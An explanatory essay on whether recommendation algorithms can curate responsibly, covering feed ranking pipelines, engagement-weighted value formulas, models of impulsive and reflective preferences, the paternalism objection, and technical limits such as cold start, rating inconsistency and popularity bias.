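# Can Recommendation Algorithms Curate Responsibly? Their Current Limits and the Case for Human Curation

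## How a recommender chooses what to show

A recommender selects and orders items for a particular person, usually using predictions learned from past behaviour. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video in a queue, the songs in a personal mix and many of the articles on a news site. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query, so it can show people things they wouldn't know to search for. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) reports that Instagram's Explore page has hundreds of millions of visitors a day and picks for each of them from billions of photos and videos.

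People disagree about whether recommenders can curate responsibly, and critics often treat three different claims as one. The first is that recommenders cannot do better, because software that learns from clicks can only optimize for clicks. The second is that the companies that own recommenders have no reason to improve them, because whatever holds attention also earns money. The third, which some critics hold, is that machines should not do this job at all, however well they might do it. These claims need different evidence. Building a better recommender would disprove the first claim but not necessarily the second, since a company might choose not to use it. Neither result would matter much to someone who thinks machines should not choose what people read.

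Outsiders can easily confuse what a company cannot do with what it will not do. Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, according to DiResta and Kramer (2026) in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. Then, facing the attorneys general of almost every US state, it agreed to new features and settings for teenagers. DiResta is not a neutral party, since she helped build the alternative feed that the article introduces. In *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them*, Edelson says that business models drive feed designers' decisions. But she also says that nobody yet knows exactly how to make social media safer, so inability may still be part of the explanation.

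Alternatives to relying solely on a recommender include human curation, hybrid curation and chronological feeds. In human curation, people such as editors, DJs or booksellers select and order items using their own judgement. In hybrid curation, people and a recommender each make part of the selection. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predictive ranking. Posts from followed accounts are not always shown chronologically. On Instagram's main feed, software orders even these posts by predicting what the user will find most valuable, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*.

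### From billions of items to one screen

Most large recommenders work in roughly the same way. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, drawing on public documents and their own experience at several platforms. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. The system then gathers candidates that might suit the user, scores each one, and adjusts the resulting list.

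Instagram Explore first retrieves up to 1,500 photos and videos, according to Meta's public description, *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026). Some come from accounts the user has engaged with, and others resemble items the user has engaged with. A fairly lightweight model narrows these to 100, and a heavier model ranks those 100 to fill the grid on the user's screen.

Meta uses a funnel because it doesn't have enough computing power to run its best model on every item before the page has to load. The early cuts matter a good deal, because the heavy model never scores an item that retrieval missed. In the 2023 version, Meta trained the light model to predict which items the heavy model would place near the top, so whatever the final ranking rewards also shapes the earlier selection.

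X, formerly Twitter, uses a similar funnel for its default feed, "For You". Its code documentation describes two pools of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts that a similarity search finds from other accounts (X, 2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, describes how the system narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 and then shows 35. The system keeps 15 spare posts because a final check for spam, gore and other problems comes after the ranking and would otherwise leave gaps in the feed.

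### Where the predictions come from

When a recommender shows someone a post, it logs whether they scroll past, watch to the end or leave a comment. Recorded actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time are usually called engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation is an assumption, because a click doesn't itself show that the post was valuable to anyone.

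Each log entry is also a training example, recording, for instance, that a particular user saw a particular post and didn't comment. Engineers have a neural network estimate the probability of every action, compare the estimates with what the user did, and adjust the network to reduce the error. Meta can repeat this every hour as new data arrive. If the training works, users comment about one time in ten when the network estimates a 0.10 probability of a comment.

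Meta lists many actions that it predicts for Explore, including whether the user will like, save or reshare a post, follow its author, watch more than 95% of a video, or tap "Not Interested". It also lists some of the signals behind each prediction. For comments, these include how often the user has commented on that author's posts and how many comments the post already has. None of the listed comment signals distinguishes a grateful comment from a furious one.

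One person's history is thin, so recommenders lean heavily on other people's. This idea, collaborative filtering, goes back to systems of the 1990s. Suppose that people who saved a video on baking bread and a video on sharpening knives also tended to save one on cast-iron pans. The system can then offer the pans to the next person who saved the first two, without any description of what the three videos contain. (Many newer systems do also analyse content, some of them with language models, AI systems trained on text that can read an item and describe it.)

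A common modern form of the idea uses two neural networks. One turns each user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each item. Training moves a user's numbers close to those of the items that user engaged with, so items that appeal to the same people end up near each other. To find candidates, the system looks up the items nearest the user. The method suits the early stages, where speed matters most, because the system can compute the items' numbers in advance. But the two networks work separately, so they cannot use facts about a user and an item together, such as how often the user has commented on the author's posts. Meta says such facts are usually the most powerful, and saves them for the heavy model.

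All of this training data comes from how people responded to items the recommender had already shown them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) depicts this as a loop in which behaviour becomes data, data trains the algorithm, and the algorithm decides what people see next.

### The value formula

The system now has several predicted probabilities for each candidate. To put the candidates in a single order, it has to combine each one's probabilities into one number. Recommenders commonly do this with a value formula, a weighted sum of the predictions. Meta's engineers give theirs as a weight times the probability of a click, plus a weight times the probability of a like, minus a weight times the probability that the user asks to see less, and so on. They describe the total as an approximation of the item's value to the user. Meta's *How AI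 Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) acknowledges that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of that value, so the company combines many, including some based on surveys.

A small invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Take a formula with three terms, the last of which predicts whether the user would call the post worth their time:

Score = w₁ · P(comment) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P("worth my time")

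Two posts compete for the top of the feed. One is a quarrel and the other a how-to.

| Post | P(comment) | P(like) | P("worth my time") | Score with weights 10, 1, 0 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| How-to | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

With weights of 10, 1 and 0, the quarrel scores 1.05 (10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05), well above the how-to. With equal weights and the same predictions, the how-to scores twice as much as the quarrel. The how-to also overtakes the quarrel if the weights for comments and likes stay at 10 and 1 and the third weight rises from 0 past about 1.9.

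Choosing the weights is therefore a value judgement. A more accurate model would not remove that judgement, because even a perfect prediction of who will comment does not determine how much a comment is worth. This matters for the claim that recommenders cannot do better. If the system can predict the third column at all, some of what people dislike about their feeds may come from the weights, which someone can change in an afternoon.

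A company can use data to choose the weights, but it must still decide what they should maximise. One option is retention, meaning whether a user comes back to the service, for example the next day. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that platforms often want the weights that maximise retention. These are hard to find. Reliable estimates need many large, long experiments, so a team can try only a small share of the possible combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but differences between users and between sessions bias them in ways that are difficult to remove. Workshop participants did not agree on the best method.

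In August 2026 X published the weights its ranking algorithm gives to different signals, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20, and reporting the post −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. So one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some people claimed. Reports are also very rare. If a viewer has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.023 points, and a one-in-twenty chance of a like adds 0.025. According to comments in X's code, the weights partly compensate for how common each action is.

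A large weight can therefore reflect an action's rarity as well as its importance, so readers can't infer X's priorities directly from the list. Some entries are easier to interpret. For example, X raises the weight on a reply to an original post from 5 to 20 when the two people follow each other. Because the action is the same and only the relationship differs, the increase looks like a decision to favour conversation between people who know each other.

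These decisions change over time. *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the code the company released in 2023, noted that platforms tweak their weights frequently. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the newer code, a user named Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between.

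Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, then compared the posts in each user's For You feed with posts from the accounts that user followed. X was more likely to boost posts into For You if they conflicted with the user's values. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with. The comparison covers X's whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the weights.

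### Adjusting the list for variety

X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates. This keeps the scores stable, so X can reuse them when someone refreshes the feed within three minutes. But one prolific author could take the top eight places, so recommenders usually adjust the list after scoring. On Explore, this adjustment can be a simple rule against showing the same author twice in a row.

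X's version is more elaborate. An author's first post in the list keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor at 25%. A fourth post that originally scored 1.0 would fall behind another followed account's first post at 0.4. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score. X can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth place, which gives newcomers some chance of an audience. A last step weighs score against similarity so that near-duplicates don't appear close together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* suggests that most of the feed's character comes from these adjustments, and they involve judgements too, such as how much a stranger's post should count against a friend's.

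### How A/B tests decide what ships

Meta says Explore alone has hundreds of settings like these. To choose between them, companies run A/B tests, which give a changed version of a service to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between them can be attributed to the change.

According to Stray and colleagues, teams usually test a change on old logs first, then on a small group of users, and then release it gradually to everyone else. Teams often set guardrails, which limit how far any later change may lower a given measure. The measures don't always settle whether to adopt a change. If it makes the feed more varied but engagement drops, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss.

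Part of the search for good settings can run automatically. Engineers must first choose which settings to tune, one measure to maximise, and the largest acceptable fall in certain other measures. An optimisation program then tries combinations of settings on live users, sometimes for more than a month, and finds values that do well on the chosen measure.

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change using experiments that run for one or two weeks and track things like clicks and the number of items viewed, Cunningham and colleagues report. They judge teams over six to twelve months, by comparison with users who never received the new features, and judge the company as a whole by daily users and revenue. A change that looks bad after a few weeks can look good after a few months. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down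 0.5% after three weeks, and a team relying on that figure would have dropped the change. By three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than among users without the change.

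## What it would mean to curate responsibly

YouTube could justify ranking tabloid-style videos lower because watch time recovered. If watch time had stayed 0.5% lower, the company would have needed another reason to keep the change, such as viewers being glad of it or creators making fewer of these videos. It couldn't have used an A/B test to choose between such reasons. Someone has to decide what a good feed is before an experiment can show whether a change produced one.

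### Four standards and accountability

Engagement is the easiest standard to measure, and there is a serious argument for using it. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that people do spend more time on things that matter to them. But people also engage with things they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by Stray and other academics, civil-society researchers and industry veterans, disputes Zuckerberg's description of this pattern as natural, since recommenders give creators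 a reason to make such posts.

Satisfaction in the moment is how much someone enjoys an item, or thinks it worthwhile, just after seeing it. A one-question survey under a post can measure this, and would identify the posts that Zuckerberg described. It would miss the regret of someone who enjoys each of sixty clips in an evening and then wishes they had gone to bed, because no single clip caused it.

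Endorsed value is how good a user judges a recommendation to have been for them, on reflection. People can't always report this when asked. *Compass* (2026), a paper about prompting people to reflect while they scroll, describes "reflective preferences" that emerge as people keep considering their goals and how they want a feed to shape their time. It also argues that fast short-video apps suppress the moments when people might reflect this way. If so, many users have never formed this judgement, so a survey can't simply collect it.

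A recommendation can also affect people other than the user. Stray and colleagues count creators, the platform and non-users among those with a stake, and warn that society may suffer if recommenders serve only the well-being of individuals. Suppose a viewer loves a channel that mocks a private person, and still loves it after careful thought. The channel scores well on engagement, satisfaction and endorsed value, but none of these reflects the harm to the person it mocks. Some wider harms are also hard to undo. *Better Feeds* describes systemic harms as tending to be widespread, arise from feedback between the recommender and other people or institutions, undermine important rights or institutions, and persist even after engineers improve the design.

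Accountability means that someone can explain a choice and answer for it, whether or not the choice was good. A bookseller who recommends a dull novel can say why and hear the complaint, while a recommendation algorithm might make a better pick that nobody at the company could explain. Stray and colleagues include accountability in their list of values, but suggest that it matters largely because it serves more basic principles such as autonomy and justice.

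No employee picks the particular video a recommender shows, but people do choose its goals and weights, and they can answer for those. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to publish their weights, their measures of long-term value and the measures they use to judge product teams. It also wants them to withhold design changes from some users for at least 12 months, publish a comparison with users who got the changes, and let an independent auditor check it. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders, and requires independent audits of the largest platforms. But disclosure alone only explains these choices, and nobody at X, for instance, has to defend the weights it has published.

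### Two selves and one feed

The usual case for engagement assumes what economists call revealed preference, the idea that what people choose shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens when that assumption fails. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

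Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones. The platform in the model means well. It wants users to be happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- The value, v, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while that self still wants to be there.
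- The outside option, W, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- The span, q, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- The moreishness, p, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. It then wants to leave, but it can't until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing to the user and cost W each. Adding the two parts together gives:

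Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects the visit to have negative value.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, so the user wants two items per visit. The platform then makes its content steadily more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value to the user |
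|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Each increase in moreishness up to 0.8 lengthens sessions, so every A/B test along the way looks like a success. Sessions triple while the value to the user falls from 4 to zero. After one more increase, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the starting numbers, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with a value of exactly zero, provided only moreishness changes and the content was worth visiting for to begin with. They suggest that this could explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

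The table also shows a limit of Stray's argument about returning users. At a moreishness of 0.75, the user keeps coming back because each visit is still worth something, but gets only a quarter of the value that the least moreish feed would have given. Retention is therefore evidence that a feed is better than the alternatives, but only weak evidence that it is close to as good as it could be.

More data on session length wouldn't help. If we swap the two values in the feed with p at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the distribution of session lengths stays the same, with an average of six items, because the formula is symmetric in p and q. But the value to the user rises from 0 to 9, since most of those six items are now ones the user wanted.

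### Why some content behaves like junk food

Moreish content is not always bad, because the things that hook people are often things they also enjoy on reflection. Suppose that in the example above an item's value rises from 3 towards 4 as its moreishness rises from 0 towards 1. The user is best off with a moreishness of about 0.29, so a platform that removed all moreishness would make the feed slightly worse. Sessions are longest at a moreishness of about 0.85, but the user again gets nothing at that level.

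The effect of chasing engagement depends on what content the platform has to choose from. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a host serving chips with one serving salad. If the available content is like salad, with nothing very moreish and everything of roughly equal value, then maximising session length comes close to maximising value. They show that when the two goals conflict, the feed with the longest sessions must have at least one of two faults: it is more moreish than the feed that would be best for the user, or it holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items. A repair tutorial spread over ten videos, when one short video would have done, has the second fault without being moreish.

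A platform can look for signs of which kind of content it has. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. If people often leave as soon as a break reminder appears, they were probably staying on impulse. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are another warning sign. Each inference depends on an assumption about how the feature affects people, which engagement data alone can't supply. The right answer also varies between people.

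The owner in the model has no profit motive and still harms its users, because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. So recommenders can do badly even when their owners don't profit from it. Real owners may also have bad incentives, but fixing those wouldn't stop them from mismeasuring what users prefer.

The model is theoretical, and nobody can measure p from a real feed. It also assumes that people judge accurately whether a visit will be worth it. Someone who expects to watch for ten minutes but always stays for an hour might keep opening the app even though the visits aren't worth it, which would make things worse than the table suggests. The model also treats users' preferences as fixed, so it leaves out any changes the recommendations cause. A later formal paper, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), adds that maximising engagement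 can go wrong even when user and platform have no conflict of interest. If people react more often to some kinds of content than to others, the algorithm can favour those kinds.

### Enrichment and temptation

Kleinberg and colleagues ask how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which item they pick. In their model each item has two scores for a given user: enrichment, which is whatever the user genuinely wants to get out of it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks whichever option has the highest choice score:

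Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ (between 0 and 1) is the weight the person gives to enrichment when choosing. The options always include something off the platform, such as sleep, study or another app. In the model, people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item afterwards than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection.

An invented example shows why recommending the most enriching item can fail. Let λ be 0.25.

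| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Phone game (off the platform) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 7 | 5.75 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user plays the phone game and gets a benefit of 1. If it recommends the science show, the user watches that and gets 6. If it then adds the cat video, the user switches to that and gets 2. The extra recommendation reduces the user's benefit by two thirds, though it could do no harm if people ignored what they didn't want.

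Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for what the user will do instead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything about its users except which outside option they have at that moment. In practice, the platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation from clicks and ratings, and ask users about their lives outside the platform.

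In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this policy beat recommending by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone and by temptation alone. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks also beat recommending by ratings, because it kept people away from something worse. The policy also did best in a test with real film ratings from the site MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that the ratings reflect enrichment alone. The results suggest that the policy works if people behave as the model describes, but they don't show whether people do. The researchers also think the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it.

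### What would count as evidence

Both models need a measure of what users want on reflection, and neither supplies one. *Better Feeds* at least defines long-term user value, as "outcomes that align with individual users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". This is close to endorsed value, but it leans towards what people hope for beforehand, while endorsed value also covers their verdict afterwards. The definition concerns only the user, and *Better Feeds* deals with part of the harm to others separately, by asking platforms outside the United States to measure and disclose their recommenders' effects on at-risk groups.

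The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a two-page companion, sets out what platforms may offer as evidence of long-term value to users. The most robust evidence is the preferences people set through controls. Only a fraction of users use the controls, so a platform can also look at which accounts people follow, survey a sample of users, or predict everyone else's answers from that survey. It can also convene a small group of users to deliberate at length about what the recommender should aim for. Engagement alone is not enough. As a check, outside researchers can survey users about regret and loss of self-control, and a platform that causes either in meaningful numbers of people is failing them.

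Some of this evidence is weaker than its place on the list suggests. *Better Feeds* itself classes follows as ambiguous, because people follow accounts they dislike to keep an eye on them. *Compass* describes in-feed controls as too sparse and general to model an individual's preferences, and points out that tapping "not interested" on one video does little to make people think about their viewing as a whole. Tapping a control can also be as impulsive as liking a post. The institute's main rule still seems right. A platform that says its feed serves users in the long run should have to show that some users agreed when asked.

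### Four hard cases

Someone opens a video app at eleven, scrolls until two and regrets it at breakfast. The session scores well on engagement, and might do so on surveys after each clip, despite having little endorsed value. The two-selves model offers a plausible account of how this happens. Regret is more useful as a warning sign than as a measure to minimise. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a user who avoids the platform altogether has no regrets either, so a feed could eliminate regret by being dull enough to drive everyone away. *Better Feeds* cites research in which adolescents often report losing track of time on social media late at night. It says that engagement-based feeds plausibly contribute to poor sleep and its effects, but that the connection needs more research.

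The saved documentary is harder, because here the user's stated wish looks unreliable. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour "Lawrence of Arabia", returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. The wish was real, but evenings at home had offered easier options. An engagement-based system would have concluded from the returned DVD that the author didn't want to see the film. That inference is sometimes right, since people do save films only because they would like to be the sort of person who watches them. A recommender that put the film at the top of the screen every tired weeknight would have respected the author's wish without getting the film watched. It would do better to offer something lighter on those nights and the film on a free Sunday.

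Endorsed value does not inherently favour documentaries, however. A nurse might decide, after thinking about it, that she wants half an hour of celebrity gossip after a shift. For her, gossip is enriching in the sense that Anwar and colleagues intend, and a recommender that replaced it with lectures would be failing her. The gossip can still be too compelling if it keeps her well past the half hour she wanted. And if it involves a teenager's leaked photographs, it is objectionable because it harms the teenager, even though the nurse has thought about what she wants.

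Engagement can help the recovering gambler. Anwar and colleagues consider a user whose alternative to the platform is online gambling. An informational video about language models won't hold this person's attention, but an entertaining science programme might, and even cat videos are better than betting. The danger is that a feed trained on old clicks will offer betting tips. If the user has asked the platform to block gambling content, it should do so, even if all the user's later clicks favour gambling content.

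But suppose the same person removes the block at midnight and searches for odds. Stray and colleagues raise a similar question about someone with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos, asking whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart the request. The earlier instruction may well be the more considered one, but people also change their minds for good reasons, and a platform can't easily tell a relapse from a recovery. Without an earlier instruction, the platform would have to infer an addiction from someone's behaviour before acting, which many people would rightly resent. A delay before the block comes off, which the user agreed to when setting it, avoids most of these problems.

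### The paternalism objection

A critic could say that engineers shouldn't decide which of a person's wants are the real ones. Someone who watches football clips for three hours every night has apparently chosen to. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the reflective self's point of view as a starting assumption and don't show that it is the true self. Reflective answers can also mislead, since people may report the taste they think they ought to have. And a company that claims to know what its users would want on reflection has an excuse to overrule almost anything they do.

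Anwar and colleagues reply that their system imposes no moral constraints beyond the user's own desires, and that any recommender has to serve one self or the other. They compare it to libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's idea that institutions may steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement, and predict that users would always choose theirs. That prediction assumes that the reflective self makes the choice. By their own account of temptation, the same person might well switch to the engagement-based system later if it were one tap away.

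Every ranking reflects some standard. If a feed is ranked by clicks, someone decided that clicks are what matter. Even a chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often. A list has to have some order, so nobody who makes one can avoid choosing a standard.

This reply shows that following people's clicks isn't neutral, but not that a company's guess about their deeper wishes should take priority. There is little paternalism in hiding betting clips because the user asked the platform to, since the user is overruling their own later impulses. The charge of paternalism is much stronger if the platform hides them because a model predicts that the user would be better off, and the user should at least be able to find out and object. The institute proposes that platforms in the United States offer adults a recommender built for long-term value and make it the default only for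 minors. For other countries, it proposes making that recommender the default for everyone.

The objection does not apply to harm that a recommendation does to people other than the viewer. A platform can stop promoting a video of a stranger's humiliation to protect the stranger, without claiming to know what is good for the viewer.

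## What current recommenders can and cannot predict

A platform that wanted to maximise endorsed value would still have to predict it, mostly from records of clicks and viewing time. Some of its mistakes would come from thin data, and better models could reduce those. Others would persist however good the model was, because the records don't contain the information needed to avoid them. So whether recommenders can do better depends partly on which mistakes people are complaining about.

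### Clicks and silence are ambiguous

Lerman argues that fast, emotional responses are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more consistent. If so, a model trained for accuracy would learn most about these responses, even though they reveal the least about a person's considered judgement. Lerman doesn't test this explanation, but companies' own reports show how hard such behaviour is to interpret.

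YouTube's engineers, for example, compared a new system for finding candidate videos with their best existing one. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that people watched the new system's long videos for 28% less time per view but got through a 32% larger share of each one, presumably because the new system chose shorter videos. Which system did better depends on whether watch time or completion matters more, and neither figure shows which videos people were gladder to have seen.

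A lack of response is no clearer, because someone who scrolls past a post may have found it dull or may have read it in two seconds and agreed. Netflix's engineers leave very short plays out of the viewing histories they give to a new ranking model, and treat long plays and strong explicit feedback as successes (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026, *GenRec*). These rules remove a lot of accidental behaviour, but they would still count a film as a success if it played to the end while the viewer slept.

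### New users and new items

Collaborative filtering relies on other people's reactions, so it has no data to work with when a video has just been posted or a user has just joined. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. It causes the most trouble with breaking news, where human editors have an advantage because they can judge a story before anyone has clicked on it.

An invented example shows why even a few reactions don't help much. Suppose viewers finish 30% of the films they start on a streaming service. A sensible system won't take a film's first ten viewers at face value, so it mixes their behaviour with the overall average, which it might count as 50 extra viewings:

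Estimated completion = (viewers who finished + 15) / (all viewers + 50)

| Film | Viewers | Finished | Observed rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established hit | 10,000 | 5,500 | 55% | 54.9% |
| New film | 10 | 6 | 60% | 35.0% |
| New film, after more viewings | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 58.6% |

The caution is justified because six out of ten could easily be luck. But the new film has to reach hundreds of people before its estimate passes the hit's, and its low estimate keeps it from reaching them. The service can show the film to some people anyway, as X does with little-seen posts, but it risks giving them a worse recommendation.

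Recommenders usually show new users whatever is popular with people like them. LinkedIn's older system drew candidate posts from lists of those trending worldwide, in the member's region and in the member's industry, as Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*.

### People disagree with themselves

Someone who gives a film four stars today may give it three next month. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver measured this in 2009, in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, by having people rate the same films on three occasions. The typical gap between two ratings by the same person was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on how the researchers made the comparison. (They used root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large differences extra weight.)

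This inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus a random error, and the errors on different days are independent and typically the same size. The typical gap between two ratings is then √2 times the typical error in one, so the typical error is about 0.39 to 0.58 stars. Even a system that predicted everyone's stable opinion exactly would typically miss their next rating by that much.

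Recommenders of the time had not reached this limit. Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict its customers' ratings also ended in 2009, and the winning entry was off by 0.857 stars, compared with 0.953 for Netflix's own system. The comparison with the limit is rough, because the two groups of raters differed and Netflix collected its ratings over several years, during which some people's tastes will have changed.

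The limit also depends on what data the system has. Some of the apparent randomness comes from mood, company and time of day, and a model given the hour and the device can predict part of it. A recommender can also be useful without predicting ratings exactly, as long as it usually ranks the better film higher.

### Why hits crowd out niche titles

Popular items have two advantages. The system has more data about them, as in the example above, and people see them more often, which generates still more data. The MusicLab experiment, published in 2006, isolated the effect of visibility. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, which the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate in each copy of the experiment, but they differed from copy to copy. A song's quality, as judged by people who couldn't see the download counts, poorly predicted its success.

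Personalisation, which MusicLab lacked, could work against this effect by finding the right audience for a lesser-known title. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes when it should do so. In the paper's model, each viewer has one best title, and a recommender that fails to identify it recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm therefore benefits a group of titles in proportion to the share of viewers who like that group best, multiplied by the increase in the chance of identifying their best title.

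Viewers who like hits best already get them. Suppose moderately popular titles are best for 30% of viewers and niche titles for 5%. If a better algorithm raises the chance of a correct match by ten percentage points for both groups, six more viewers in every 200 will get the right moderately popular title, but only one more will get the right niche title.

In early 2025, Aridor and colleagues ran a 60-day experiment on about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers to test whether better algorithms reduce popularity bias. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with minimal effect on the most niche ones. All the researchers worked for Netflix, but the experiment was large and randomized, so it is good evidence that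 popularity bias shrinks as algorithms improve, at least on a mature service.

### Why recommenders repeat themselves

A model trained on past choices gives its highest scores to similar items. If someone has only watched cookery videos, the data contain no evidence of whether they would enjoy one about astronomy.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) describes how Google tried to get around this on a video platform with billions of users. A language model read the titles of videos a person had watched, wrote short descriptions of their interests, and suggested related topics that would be new to them. The platform's existing software then found videos for both the old and the new interests and selected which to show.

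Videos from the new topics got 41% fewer impressions than videos from the established ones, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The researchers conclude that the ranking model is poor at surfacing unfamiliar content. That is plausible, since the higher watch rate suggests that videos from new topics had to be more appealing to be shown, but it isn't certain. The model showed only the new-topic videos it scored highest, and the ones it didn't show may have been worse.

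### Why success on stored data can fail live

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding the last thing each person chose and checking whether the system ranks it near the top. A common score is recall at ten, which here is the share of cases in which the hidden item is among the system's top ten recommendations. These tests cost little to run and put no users at risk. Their main weakness is that people could only choose from what an earlier system had shown them. If a new system recommends something better that the person never saw, the test counts it as a mistake.

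Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, which used YouTube viewing histories. The video a person watched next was among the 30 recorded recommendations in only 1.1% of cases, partly because automated accounts had collected the recommendations later by replaying the histories. The researchers therefore measured how highly each system ranked the candidate most similar to that video. By this measure, YouTube's own order did no better than chance. But when the video itself was among the recommendations, YouTube ranked it well above chance, so the similarity measure had understated how well its recommender worked.

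LinkedIn's stored-data test has a different weakness. It counts a post as correct if the site's final ranking model would have placed it near the top, so a new system scores well by picking the same posts as that model. This helps engineers who want the two stages to work together, but the test can't show whether members would prefer posts that the ranking model underrates.

Even a good test on stored data is a poor predictor of the size of the live effect. Netflix's GenRec, a ranking model built on a language model, beat the existing model by about 1.6% on a stored-data measure of ranking quality and by 0.006% on the company's core measure in a live test. The two percentages are on different scales, so the smaller live figure doesn't necessarily mean that most of the improvement disappeared, but nobody could have calculated it from the stored-data result.

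In 2019 Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to reproduce 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and fairly simple methods often beat six of those. Much of the apparent academic progress had come from comparing new methods with badly tuned old ones.

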